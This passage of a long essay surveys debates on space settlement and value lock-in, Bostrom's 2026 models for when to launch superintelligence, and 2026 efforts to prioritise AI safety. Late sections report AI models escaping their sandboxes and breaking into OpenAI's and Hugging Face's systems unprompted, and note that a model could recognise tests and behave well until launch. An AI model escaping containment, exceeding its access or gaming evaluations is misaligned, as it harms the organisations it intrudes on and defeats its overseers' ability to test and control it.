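A commenter objected that moral values will adapt as society develops. They always have, but partly because rulers die and their successors think differently. Forethought's paper argues that AI could remove this source of change, because a regime could copy its values exactly into AI systems that run the state for ever. Without such systems, settlers' values would probably drift. Ord considers the opposite danger, that a civilisation's values might drift so far over billions of years that its original aims fail. The concern about lock-in therefore applies mostly to settlement with very capable, obedient AI.

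Existing law would do little to restrain the first settlers. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space. *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City*, by the Space Settlement Institute, which campaigns for settlement, points out that the treaty doesn't mention private property. Many lawyers reply that a company can't own land that its government has no right to claim, but since 2015 American law has let companies own the materials they extract. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, thinks that legal precedent on Earth probably applies to missions to other stars too, but a court on Earth would have no way to evict anyone there.

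Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that governments should be kept from allocating space resources too early, and that treaties on the subject should expire unless countries renew them. Countries will find it easiest to agree on such rules while nobody knows who would gain from breaking them. For example, they signed the Outer Space Treaty two years before the first Moon landing.

### Settlement as a cause of war

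Émile Torres, who later co-wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle*, thinks no government could keep the peace between star systems. In a 2018 paper in the journal *Futures*, Torres called every second of delay in settling space "immensely desirable", almost the opposite of Bostrom's opening calculation. The blog post *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) sets out the argument step by step, and Torres wrote a shorter version for the magazine *Nautilus*.

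Settlers on different worlds would face different conditions and use technology to alter their bodies and minds. Eventually they would become separate species, with different languages, religions and emotions, and might doubt that the other species were conscious. They would find it hard to trust one another. Each would arm itself in case of attack, and the others would see its weapons as a sign that it was planning one. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when no side wants one.

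On Earth, governments and the threat of retaliation help to prevent such wars. Torres expects both to fail in space. A call for help from a star 20 light years away would take 20 years to arrive, and a police ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 years to reach the star. The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim can identify the attacker and survives to strike back. Among billions of species, an attacker might stay anonymous. It might also have a weapon that left no survivors, such as a redirected asteroid or, in Torres's most extreme example, a particle accelerator that destroyed the universe.

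Torres would therefore replace Bostrom's Maxipok rule with maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* objects that such reasoning gives far too much weight to far-fetched possibilities. Torres's premises show at most that nobody can rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. Staying on Earth also has terrible worst outcomes, so maximin doesn't clearly favour it.

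The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work inspired Torres's paper, focuses on dangers closer to Earth in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that the most consequential use of space so far has been the ballistic missile, which made nuclear war easier to start and harder to stop. Technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also be used to push them towards it. Settlers might develop technologies that governments on Earth had restrained. AI is an obvious candidate, since a laboratory on Mars could continue research that a treaty had halted on Earth. Deudney would keep satellites and scientific missions but give up large-scale settlement for the foreseeable future. His argument doesn't depend on new species or interstellar fleets, so it is more relevant than Torres's to anything that could happen this century.

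### Ćirković's reply

Ćirković answered Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He accuses Torres of giving future beings the motives of present humans. He argues that natural selection made people aggressive and partial to their relatives, and that beings who design themselves would leave these traits behind. This is his weakest point, because a security dilemma requires only uncertainty. Two civilisations without these traits could each calculate that it was safer to strike first. He grants that conflicting goals could also cause wars, but says Torres must show that they would do so often.

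His argument about weapons is stronger. A weapon would have to release about 6 × 10^50 joules to scatter the stars of the Milky Way, which is what you would get by converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy. The destruction would then take tens or hundreds of millions of years. This is a good answer to Torres's talk of weapons that could destroy a galaxy, but a large asteroid would be enough to ruin a planet.

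Ćirković also complains that Torres treats three different projects as one: settling the solar system, nearby stars, and the galaxy and beyond. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours. Between neighbouring stars they take years or decades, a delay he thinks long-lived people could manage about as well as ancient empires managed theirs. The delays would rule out any shared government only across the whole galaxy or between galaxies. The comparison with empires is less reassuring than he intends, since distant provinces often rebelled, but he is right that Torres's argument hardly applies to a town on Mars.

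He also thinks interstellar conquest would hardly ever be worthwhile. Invaders would be at the end of a very long supply line, and desperate defenders could destroy anything worth stealing, while billions of other stars would have no defenders. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* similarly asks why anyone would care what neighbours 200 light years away were doing. These are good reasons to doubt that the wars Torres fears would happen, but they strengthen Forethought's worry, because if attacking a settled star is hopeless, nobody can rescue the victims of a cruel society there.

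Ćirković objects on moral grounds that Torres treats diversity itself as the danger. People who redesign themselves will also become more different from one another on Earth, where their enemies are much closer, so Torres's argument would justify suppressing differences there too. Ćirković blames the worst crimes in history on attempts to impose uniformity. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban on settlement, but a weaker one to a temporary delay, which need not restrict how anyone on Earth lives.

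Finally, Ćirković asks what would happen if humanity never left Earth. A natural disaster would eventually kill everyone, and some other intelligent species might settle the galaxy and treat its inhabitants worse. If Torres is right about war, that species might also attack Earth, though Torres assumes that no such species exists. But these dangers are remote. Ćirković's figure for extinction by an asteroid, which is in line with Ord's, comes to one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. Torres agrees that people must leave before the sun makes Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. So although Ćirković has a strong case against staying for ever, his case against waiting a few centuries is weak.

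### Whether a wait could hold

In 2026 a temporary ban would be fairly easy to monitor. Only a few countries and companies can send anything beyond Earth's orbit, and they launch large rockets from known sites. Monitoring would become much harder once industry spread through the solar system. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute's worth of the sun's output. An agreement would have to be in force before anyone could launch such probes in secret.

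Waiting thousands of years would be a much bigger task. For the wait to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the risk of it breaking down would have to be below about one in 14,000 each year. Felix Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that such a wait would take radically different political institutions, perhaps a world government, and would force many people to give up potential gains. Such a government might itself be the kind of lock-in that the wait was supposed to prevent. If ending the wait required a broad consensus, a small group that had grown used to it could block the decision for ever. A wait of ten or twenty years, with a fixed date for review, avoids most of these problems.

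Even a short wait would reward any group that cheated by launching early. Humanity as a whole would lose one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies by waiting a year, but a single competitor could lose nearly all of them. If two groups launch equally fast probes from the solar system a year apart, the earlier probes reach every star first, and defenders have the advantage after that. The later group can win only with better technology. If one group launched at 90% of the speed of light and a rival launched ten years later at 99%, the rival's probes would overtake the others about 99 light years out and be the first to reach everything beyond that point. A group that expected its own technology to improve quickly would have less reason to cheat, but it couldn't be sure that its rivals would reason the same way.

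People would have less to gain from racing to claim space if they already owned a share of it. MacAskill has suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people and letting them trade. He guessed that each might get a thousand galaxies, though on Ord's count of reachable galaxies it would be two. But this would settle who owns space before people had done the reflection that was supposed to inform such decisions, and someone would still have to enforce the division. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* discusses enforcing it by requiring every probe to carry a superintelligent AI that stops the new colony from seizing stars that belong to others. The AI would be on the spot, so it would not face the distances that make Torres's police ineffective. But it would have to remain trustworthy for millions of years with nobody able to repair it.

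That plan needs safe AI first, and so does almost any settlement of other stars. Machines would have to run the probes and build the first settlements years or centuries away from human help, and a badly aligned system could spread faster than anyone could chase it. A hostile superintelligence on Earth would also ignore a ban on launches. Waiting protects people from settlers who control their AI, but only if the AI can be controlled in the first place. This makes AI safety the more urgent task, whatever one thinks about space settlement.

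But safe AI would not be enough to end the wait, because it would give the first settlers the obedient machines they needed to make their own values permanent. Someone who accepts the argument about lock-in should want to hold back interstellar probes until there is also a fair way to decide their purpose. The argument gives much less reason to stop a research station on the Moon, which its owners could abandon and other people could reach in days. Large claims on the solar system's energy and materials fall in between, and would need rules before anyone had the machines to take those resources.

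### Suffering, and the people alive now

Bostrom assumed that the lives in his calculation would be worth living. He called this a weak assumption, but people who prioritize preventing suffering don't accept it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* argues that settlement would probably multiply suffering even if people kept control of the future, for instance by spreading wild animals to other planets. The group's essay *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, since it makes a future more likely without reliably making it better. For people with these priorities, the galaxies that become unreachable each year may not be a loss.

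The long reflection offers such people only limited reassurance. Its supporters say that wise descendants can decide not to settle space if suffering turns out to matter most. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, replies that a future run by careful, compassionate people needs the least protection. He expects most future suffering to come from events passing a point of no return before they are in charge. His argument favours working now to prevent the worst outcomes of AI over planning a reflection that may never happen.

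Ćirković answers that wild animals will suffer on Earth and elsewhere whether or not people leave, and that Torres ignores the good lives that settlement would create. He is wrong that those lives would compensate for the suffering even on the most suffering-averse theories, because some of those theories hold that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering. His better reply to people who hold such theories is that other species might settle the galaxy with less concern for suffering than humans have. This argument works only if such species exist and humans are kinder than those species.

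Rejecting the impersonal view also changes the conclusion. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, explains that on a strict person-affecting view nobody loses anything by never being born, so most of the loss Bostrom attributes to delay disappears. A moderate version gives some weight to creating happy lives, so the huge number of possible future people matters again. Gottlieb cites an estimate of 10^15 future people, which assumes a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion people per century. Even if each counted for a thousandth as much as someone alive today, together they would outweigh the present population more than a hundred times.

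People alive now might benefit from a ban that stopped one company or country from seizing the solar system, but hardly any of them would benefit from 10,000 years of philosophy. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life, on average, from each of the six billion people then alive. He called this a large disaster, but one roughly comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. Counting only these losses, reducing existential risk would no longer outweigh everything else.

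He added, however, that some living people would gain enormously if medicine or advanced machines could keep them alive long enough to enjoy the resources of space, and he thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. These people would have to survive until the technology arrived, so someone who holds the strict view would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first, and might want both safe AI and space settlement sooner than Ord or MacAskill would.

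## Longer lives and the best date to launch superintelligence

In a working paper from early 2026, Bostrom looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the longest and best lives. He weighs the risk that the launch fails against the risk that people die before any launch. The paper leaves out future generations, who dominated his earlier arguments about existential risk.

Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery, because a patient who declines the operation is still ill, unlike a healthy person who declines to play roulette. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he remarks that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The surgery comparison works well for a single patient, but a failed launch might also kill the patient's children, who would survive a failed operation.

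### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such young people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

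(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

A more general version allows for the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is in each period. Launching at once gives people more good life on average if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If superintelligence fails to cure ageing and adds only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit is 33%, or 67% if life after the launch is twice as good.

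The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year of life in the 34th century as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year now. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 present years and the 40-year life about 18, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%.

### Waiting for safer AI

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's first timing model, 2.5% of people die each year until the launch, which corresponds to 40 remaining years. Meanwhile safety work lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk today is *p*₀ and it falls at a continuous rate *r*, the wait that maximises life expectancy is

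*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. These are some of the results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | now | now | now | now | now |
| 1% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | about 31 years |
| 10% | now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
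| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but this looks like a misprint, since his formula gives about 31.)

If the risk from launching superintelligence is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, launching now would give the average person 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years raises this to about 910 because the risk falls to 19%, even though about a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. Long waits are best only when the risk starts very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. With faster progress, the system is fairly safe soon anyway, and with very slow progress, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls.

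Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. He discounts future years by 3%, assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. With the degree of caution he takes from research in health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. The best waits change as follows:

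| Model | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 80%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | now | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| And caution about gambles | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

The first two columns change by only a few years. The third changes much more, and its results are hard to accept as advice. In the model, the best choice is to launch after 31.7 years, even though the risk would still be 58%.

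### Moving fast and then pausing

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady pace. Bostrom expects it to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers will be able to study the actual system and use it in their work. In his more detailed model, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% for the following year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The risk would fall by almost half in the first 1.3 years.

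It therefore makes sense to pause briefly between building AGI and deploying it widely. Suppose that AGI is five years away and that safety work reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. If launching AGI today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause is about nine months. The best pause is 1.3 years for a 50% risk and 2.2 years for an 80% risk.

If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do better to build it sooner, because the productive period of research would then start earlier. In the 50% example, the best plan is to build AGI immediately and deploy it 1.3 years later. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

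Both parts of this advice depend on the pause. The table below uses the same example to show how much each plan would reduce the risk.

| Plan | Deployment | Risk at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Build AGI now, then pause | after 1.3 years | 26% |
| Build AGI now, but the pause fails | at once | 50% |
| Build AGI in five years, then pause | after 6.3 years | 20% |
| Build AGI in five years, but the pause fails | after 5 years | 39% |

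If 2.5% of people die each year, hurrying improves a typical person's chance of living until deployment and then surviving it only if the pause is at least 55% likely to hold. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding extinction has even less reason to hurry, because the faster plan carries a higher risk at deployment whether or not the pause holds.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could fail or do harm. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive if a leading developer uses its own lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most. In his model, 3.6 months of work on a finished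 AGI would cut the risk by about 30%, a worthwhile reduction that still leaves most of the risk.

He also considers what would happen if people didn't know the risk and had to learn about it from tests, launching early after good results and late after bad ones. In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, with AGI already available, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, and the risk rises slightly because people launch sooner after good results. He assumes that a dangerous system fails tests in proportion to how dangerous it is. Testing would help much less if the system could recognise a test and behave well until launch.

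### A rule for choosing the date

A simpler calculation shows why mortality matters so much in these models. Suppose that people want only to be alive at the launch and to survive it. If they face a yearly danger *m* while they wait, and the launch has a risk *p*, their chance after *t* years is

e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*)

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at the rate *m*. It raises the second, because *p* falls at the rate *r*, and the proportional gain is *r* × *p* / (1 − *p*). People should wait as long as this gain is larger than *m* and launch when the two are equal, which happens when

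*p* = *m* / (*m* + *r*)

In other words, the best time to launch is when safety stops improving faster than background risk accumulates. Bostrom notes that Binder (2021) reached the same condition in a minimal model that weighs the state risk of waiting against the step risk of superintelligence.

For example, let the risk start at 50% and fall at a continuous rate of 10% a year. At first, the chance of a successful launch grows by 10% of its value each year, from 50% towards 55%, while only 2.5% of people die, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. When the risk has fallen to 20%, the chance of success is 80% and grows by only two percentage points a year. That is 2.5% of 80%, the same as the death rate, so it is time to launch. The best wait is much longer if the background danger is smaller:

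| Yearly danger while waiting | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5%, as in Bostrom's model | about 9 years | 20% |
| 0.25%, after medicine cuts mortality by 90% | about 30 years | 2.4% |
| 0.1%, counting only human extinction | about 39 years | 1.0% |

The last row suits someone who wants humanity to survive and doesn't mind which generation benefits. That person should accept a risk of only 1%, while someone who counts only people now alive should accept 20%. A government that cared only about its own survival and feared a 1% yearly chance of destruction in a nuclear war would accept about 9%.

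The calculation ignores the value of life before the launch. Including it hardly changes the first row but lengthens the wait in the second row from 30 years to about 34. At a yearly death rate of 0.25%, people would live another 400 years on average without superintelligence, so they would have less to gain from it and more to lose.

Bostrom's death rate is also too high for the near future. A constant rate of 2.5% implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but the 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. Most people now alive are young, and their death rate will rise as they age. A constant rate simplifies the calculation but overstates the harm of delay. If the rate instead starts at 0.75% and rises steadily, with the average person still having 40 years left, the best wait in the first row is about 13 years instead of 9.

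### Treating ageing first

These results suggest another possible order, in which medicine for ageing comes before superintelligence. Such medicine would save lives directly and give people now alive a reason to wait for safer AI. Lower mortality would have an even stronger effect on the best launch date if safety improved by only 1% a year. In that case, at a 50% risk, people with ordinary mortality should launch at once, whereas people with a tenth of that mortality should wait about 92 years.

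A life-extending treatment might affect the best launch date even before people receive it. Bostrom imagines becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then mean five years of ordinary mortality and 45 at a tenth of that rate, with about the same total risk of death as 9.5 years today. Most people could expect to live to see the launch.

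But waiting for a treatment makes sense only if it comes soon enough. In the simplified example, someone who doesn't wait for the treatment and launches after nine years has about a 64% chance of living to see a successful launch. If the treatment is ten years away, waiting for it and launching in year 30 raises the chance to 72%. If it is more than about 16 years away, launching in year nine is better. No existing treatment comes close to cutting mortality by 90%, so anyone who wants to wait for one has to be optimistic about medical progress.

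People would also have to be able to get the treatment. If only half the world's population received it, the best wait in the example would be 15 or 16 years instead of 30. The untreated half would want an earlier launch than the treated half, who would probably be richer and have more influence over the decision.

Treating ageing is valuable in this calculation mainly because it allows people to wait, so its value depends on whether they can delay the launch. The next table compares an immediate 90% cut in mortality with doubling the speed of safety progress. It gives a typical person's chance of living until the launch and surviving it, first if people can choose the best date and then if competition forces a launch in three years.

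| Improvement | Best date | Forced launch in three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 58% |
| Safety improves twice as fast | 74% | 67% |
| Mortality falls by 90% at once | 90% | 62% |

Anti-ageing medicine does much more for people than safety research if superintelligence can be delayed. Otherwise safety research does more, because hardly anyone would have died of old age in those three years. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and doubts that anyone can delay it therefore has little reason to put ageing ahead of AI safety, while someone who expects a halt of several decades has a good reason to fund both.

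Bostrom's own results for falling mortality are more modest. He considers an even larger improvement, in which mortality drops to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI becomes available, so that medicine alone gives people the long lives he had expected from superintelligence. He also considers a doubling of mortality, which might happen if early AI systems helped people to start wars or make biological weapons. With AGI available now, and slow progress after the first 1.3 years, the best pauses are:

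| Risk today | Ordinary mortality | Mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 | The same, with 1.5% discounting | Mortality doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

Discounting is one reason the waits are shorter. In these models, a 3% discount rate discourages waiting in much the same way as an extra 3% of deaths each year. Mortality falls from 2.5% to 0.07%, but the sum of mortality and the discount rate falls only from 5.5% to about 3.1%. If the simplified example used the same discount rate, cutting mortality by 90% would lengthen the best wait from about three years to seven, instead of from nine to 30.

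Another reason is that most of the safety progress comes early. The figures of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur because progress in the model slows at those points. Bostrom also assumes that life after the launch would be twice as good, so even people who had stopped ageing would lose something by waiting. The simplified example includes none of this, and its 30 years is an estimate for patient people whose safety research progresses steadily.

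Bostrom doubts that AI will lower mortality much before superintelligence arrives, because medical trials take years and a successful treatment then has to reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around the arrival of AGI is more likely to be for the worse. A breakthrough against ageing is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. Readers on the online forum LessWrong complained that he worked out many scenarios for safety research but never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was. The complaint is fair, because that likelihood could change the best date by decades.

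### Growth as a reason to hurry or wait

Economists have studied a similar trade-off between growth and survival. In Bostrom's summary, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing their use. As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to extra purchases, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth could then improve humanity's long-run chances by shortening the dangerous period, even if it increased the danger at first. Yudkowsky argued roughly the opposite in 2013, saying that slower growth would give AI safety researchers a better chance, and Luke Muehlhauser leaned the same way. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if societies buy the extra safety before they build the dangerous technology, but AI companies have become rich by building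 that technology.

The economist Charles Jones (2024) considered an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and asked how long a society should run it. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming ten times richer, they shouldn't risk much for it. But if the AI also lowers mortality, they can reasonably accept a much larger total risk. Bostrom's high limits also depend on the hope that superintelligence will greatly lengthen or improve people's lives, and they would be far lower if it only made people richer.

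### The old and the young

Under Bostrom's assumptions, the best launch date still depends on a person's age and health. If the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under his formula is about four months for someone who expects to live another ten years, and nearly 13 years for someone who expects another 60. People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose if the launch fails, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date.

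One could object that people who have lived 70 years have had their fair share of life, so the interests of the young should come first. Bostrom thinks this confuses having lived a long time with the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or more, in which over two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

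Whoever controls the date may also have the wrong incentives. Bostrom worries that if healthy and comfortable people always make the decision, each new group of them might prefer to wait a few more decades. This wouldn't happen in his basic model, where people launch once safety research has reduced the risk to a set level, and a new group with the same life expectancy would accept the same level. But people who expect to live longer would require a lower level. By the same reasoning, a head of government near the end of life would have a personal reason to hurry.

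### Objections and Bostrom's answers

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He thinks its narrow focus lets Bostrom encourage people to rush towards superintelligence while denying that he recommends doing so, and he has nightmares about policymakers reading the paper. Bostrom says the analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. He told readers on LessWrong that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethics and is worth studying separately. When one reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for speed, he agreed this was plausible.

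Haggstrom also objects that the people whose lives are at stake have not been asked. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, though not every person, since that would amount to a ban. He doubts that they would consent, and expects most ordinary people to find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on LessWrong that one can work out the trade-offs without saying who should decide. That is reasonable for a theoretical paper, but his comparison with surgery makes consent hard to ignore, because a surgeon who operated without it would be committing a crime however good the odds were.

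Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. On that reading, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent in the first model to certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only what raises average life expectancy, and it leaves out fairness and people's reluctance to gamble. His later models do include that reluctance, but if the risk starts at 80% and falls slowly, the best time to launch in them is still when it reaches 58%.

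Several readers said that death isn't the worst possible outcome, because a superintelligence, or the people who controlled it, might keep others alive in misery. If a failed launch led to 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the limit in the first model would fall from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom also mentions that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, which would raise the limit. Both possibilities are hard to estimate, but one failure that causes extreme suffering could outweigh many that are milder than extinction.

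The most important objection is that many existing people care about their children and would hate the world to end, even if they didn't live to see it. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for parents an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. That reply doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue. One critic asked how politicians would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. They would surely call it a catastrophe, though it would kill no one now alive. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on the distant future, and often leave debts to later generations. He is right that people don't value future generations as much as themselves, but his model gives future generations no value at all.

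Even a little concern for later generations changes the result a great deal. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best launch date for existing people is 9.4 years away. Waiting 15 years instead would lower their life expectancy by only about 4% and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 10%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for later generations, they could wait between 19 and 20 years and launch at a risk of just over 6%.

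## Attempts in 2026 to put AI safety ahead of AI capability

Bostrom's models give the best date to launch superintelligence, but are useful only if somebody can choose it. Enhanced children, brain emulations and cities on Mars also need far more time than AI companies now seem likely to allow. In 2026 the companies with the two strongest AI models both tried to slow down, and their attempts provide some evidence of how much anyone can change the order.

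### Protective technology first

In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues published *Differential Technology Development*, a paper on how governments and funders could apply Bostrom's 2002 idea. They divide protective technologies by how they reduce risk. A safety technology makes a dangerous technology less dangerous, as a containment building does for a nuclear reactor. A defensive technology protects people from the danger, as a vaccine does. A substitute offers much the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal. Alignment research produces safety technology in this sense. The AI tools with defined purposes that Gebru and Torres ask for are in effect substitutes.

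Sandbrink and colleagues point to clean energy as a success. Governments supported solar and wind power for decades while fossil fuels were cheaper, which helped bring down the price of solar and wind. Such a policy works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible, and that the policy may still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. Clean energy is a favourable example because the damage from coal builds up over decades, so a late substitute still prevents much of it, whereas an alignment method that arrived a year after a hostile superintelligence would not prevent any of the harm.

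Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought a similar idea to a wider audience in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it d/acc, short mainly for "defensive acceleration". Like the effective accelerationists, he wants faster progress, but chiefly in technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better air filters, secure software and tools that help people spot false claims. He prefers defences that need no central authority to decide who deserves protection, which avoids Bostrom's problem of identifying the "responsible" countries. But Buterin regards AI as fundamentally different from other technologies. An air filter can stop a virus no matter who made it, but nobody has a comparable defence against a machine that can outthink its users.

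Putting defence first is more promising against AI systems that are dangerous but not superintelligent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give people who protect computer systems an advantage over attackers. OpenAI wants defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack becomes widespread.

### Telling safe work from dangerous work

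All these plans need somebody to decide which technologies are protective. The physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that well-informed people he discussed examples with often disagreed, and that each side thought its answer was obvious. Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield would have protected Americans, but critics said it would also let the United States strike first with less fear of retaliation. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI or help companies control them. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who gave it only to his own side.

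Nielsen suspects that few people would now call superintelligence protective, as Bostrom did when his main worry was nanotechnology. Nielsen also wonders how much the classification depends on which danger people are discussing at the time.

AI safety research has the same ambiguity. Nielsen and many others have argued that some of it plausibly brought superintelligence closer. A common example is Christiano's technique of training models on human feedback. It makes models much better at doing what people ask, which also makes them much better products, and the success of ChatGPT drew enormous investment into AI.

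Safety tests can also do harm directly. OpenAI reports that it once reduced its models' safeguards to measure how dangerous their hacking abilities were. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

One could judge such work by its effect on the time available for safety. If a technique saves alignment researchers a year of work but brings superintelligence six months closer, they gain six months overall. If it saves them only three months, they lose three. Nobody can measure either effect reliably, and a researcher who enjoys making models more capable has a reason to be optimistic about both.

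Nielsen also worries about who makes these decisions. He thinks differential development relies on the idea that "the cure for technology is more technology", and so gives more power to the people who build technology. Markets reward safety well when customers face a risk and can see it. After several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear or is hard to measure. The danger from superintelligence has all three features, and the first accident might kill everyone.

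### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and political tools to coordinate a slowdown. One signatory added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

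OpenAI did slow down alone, twice. In August an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for testing. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. The company was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training can free chips for customers, so it may cost a company less than it seems.

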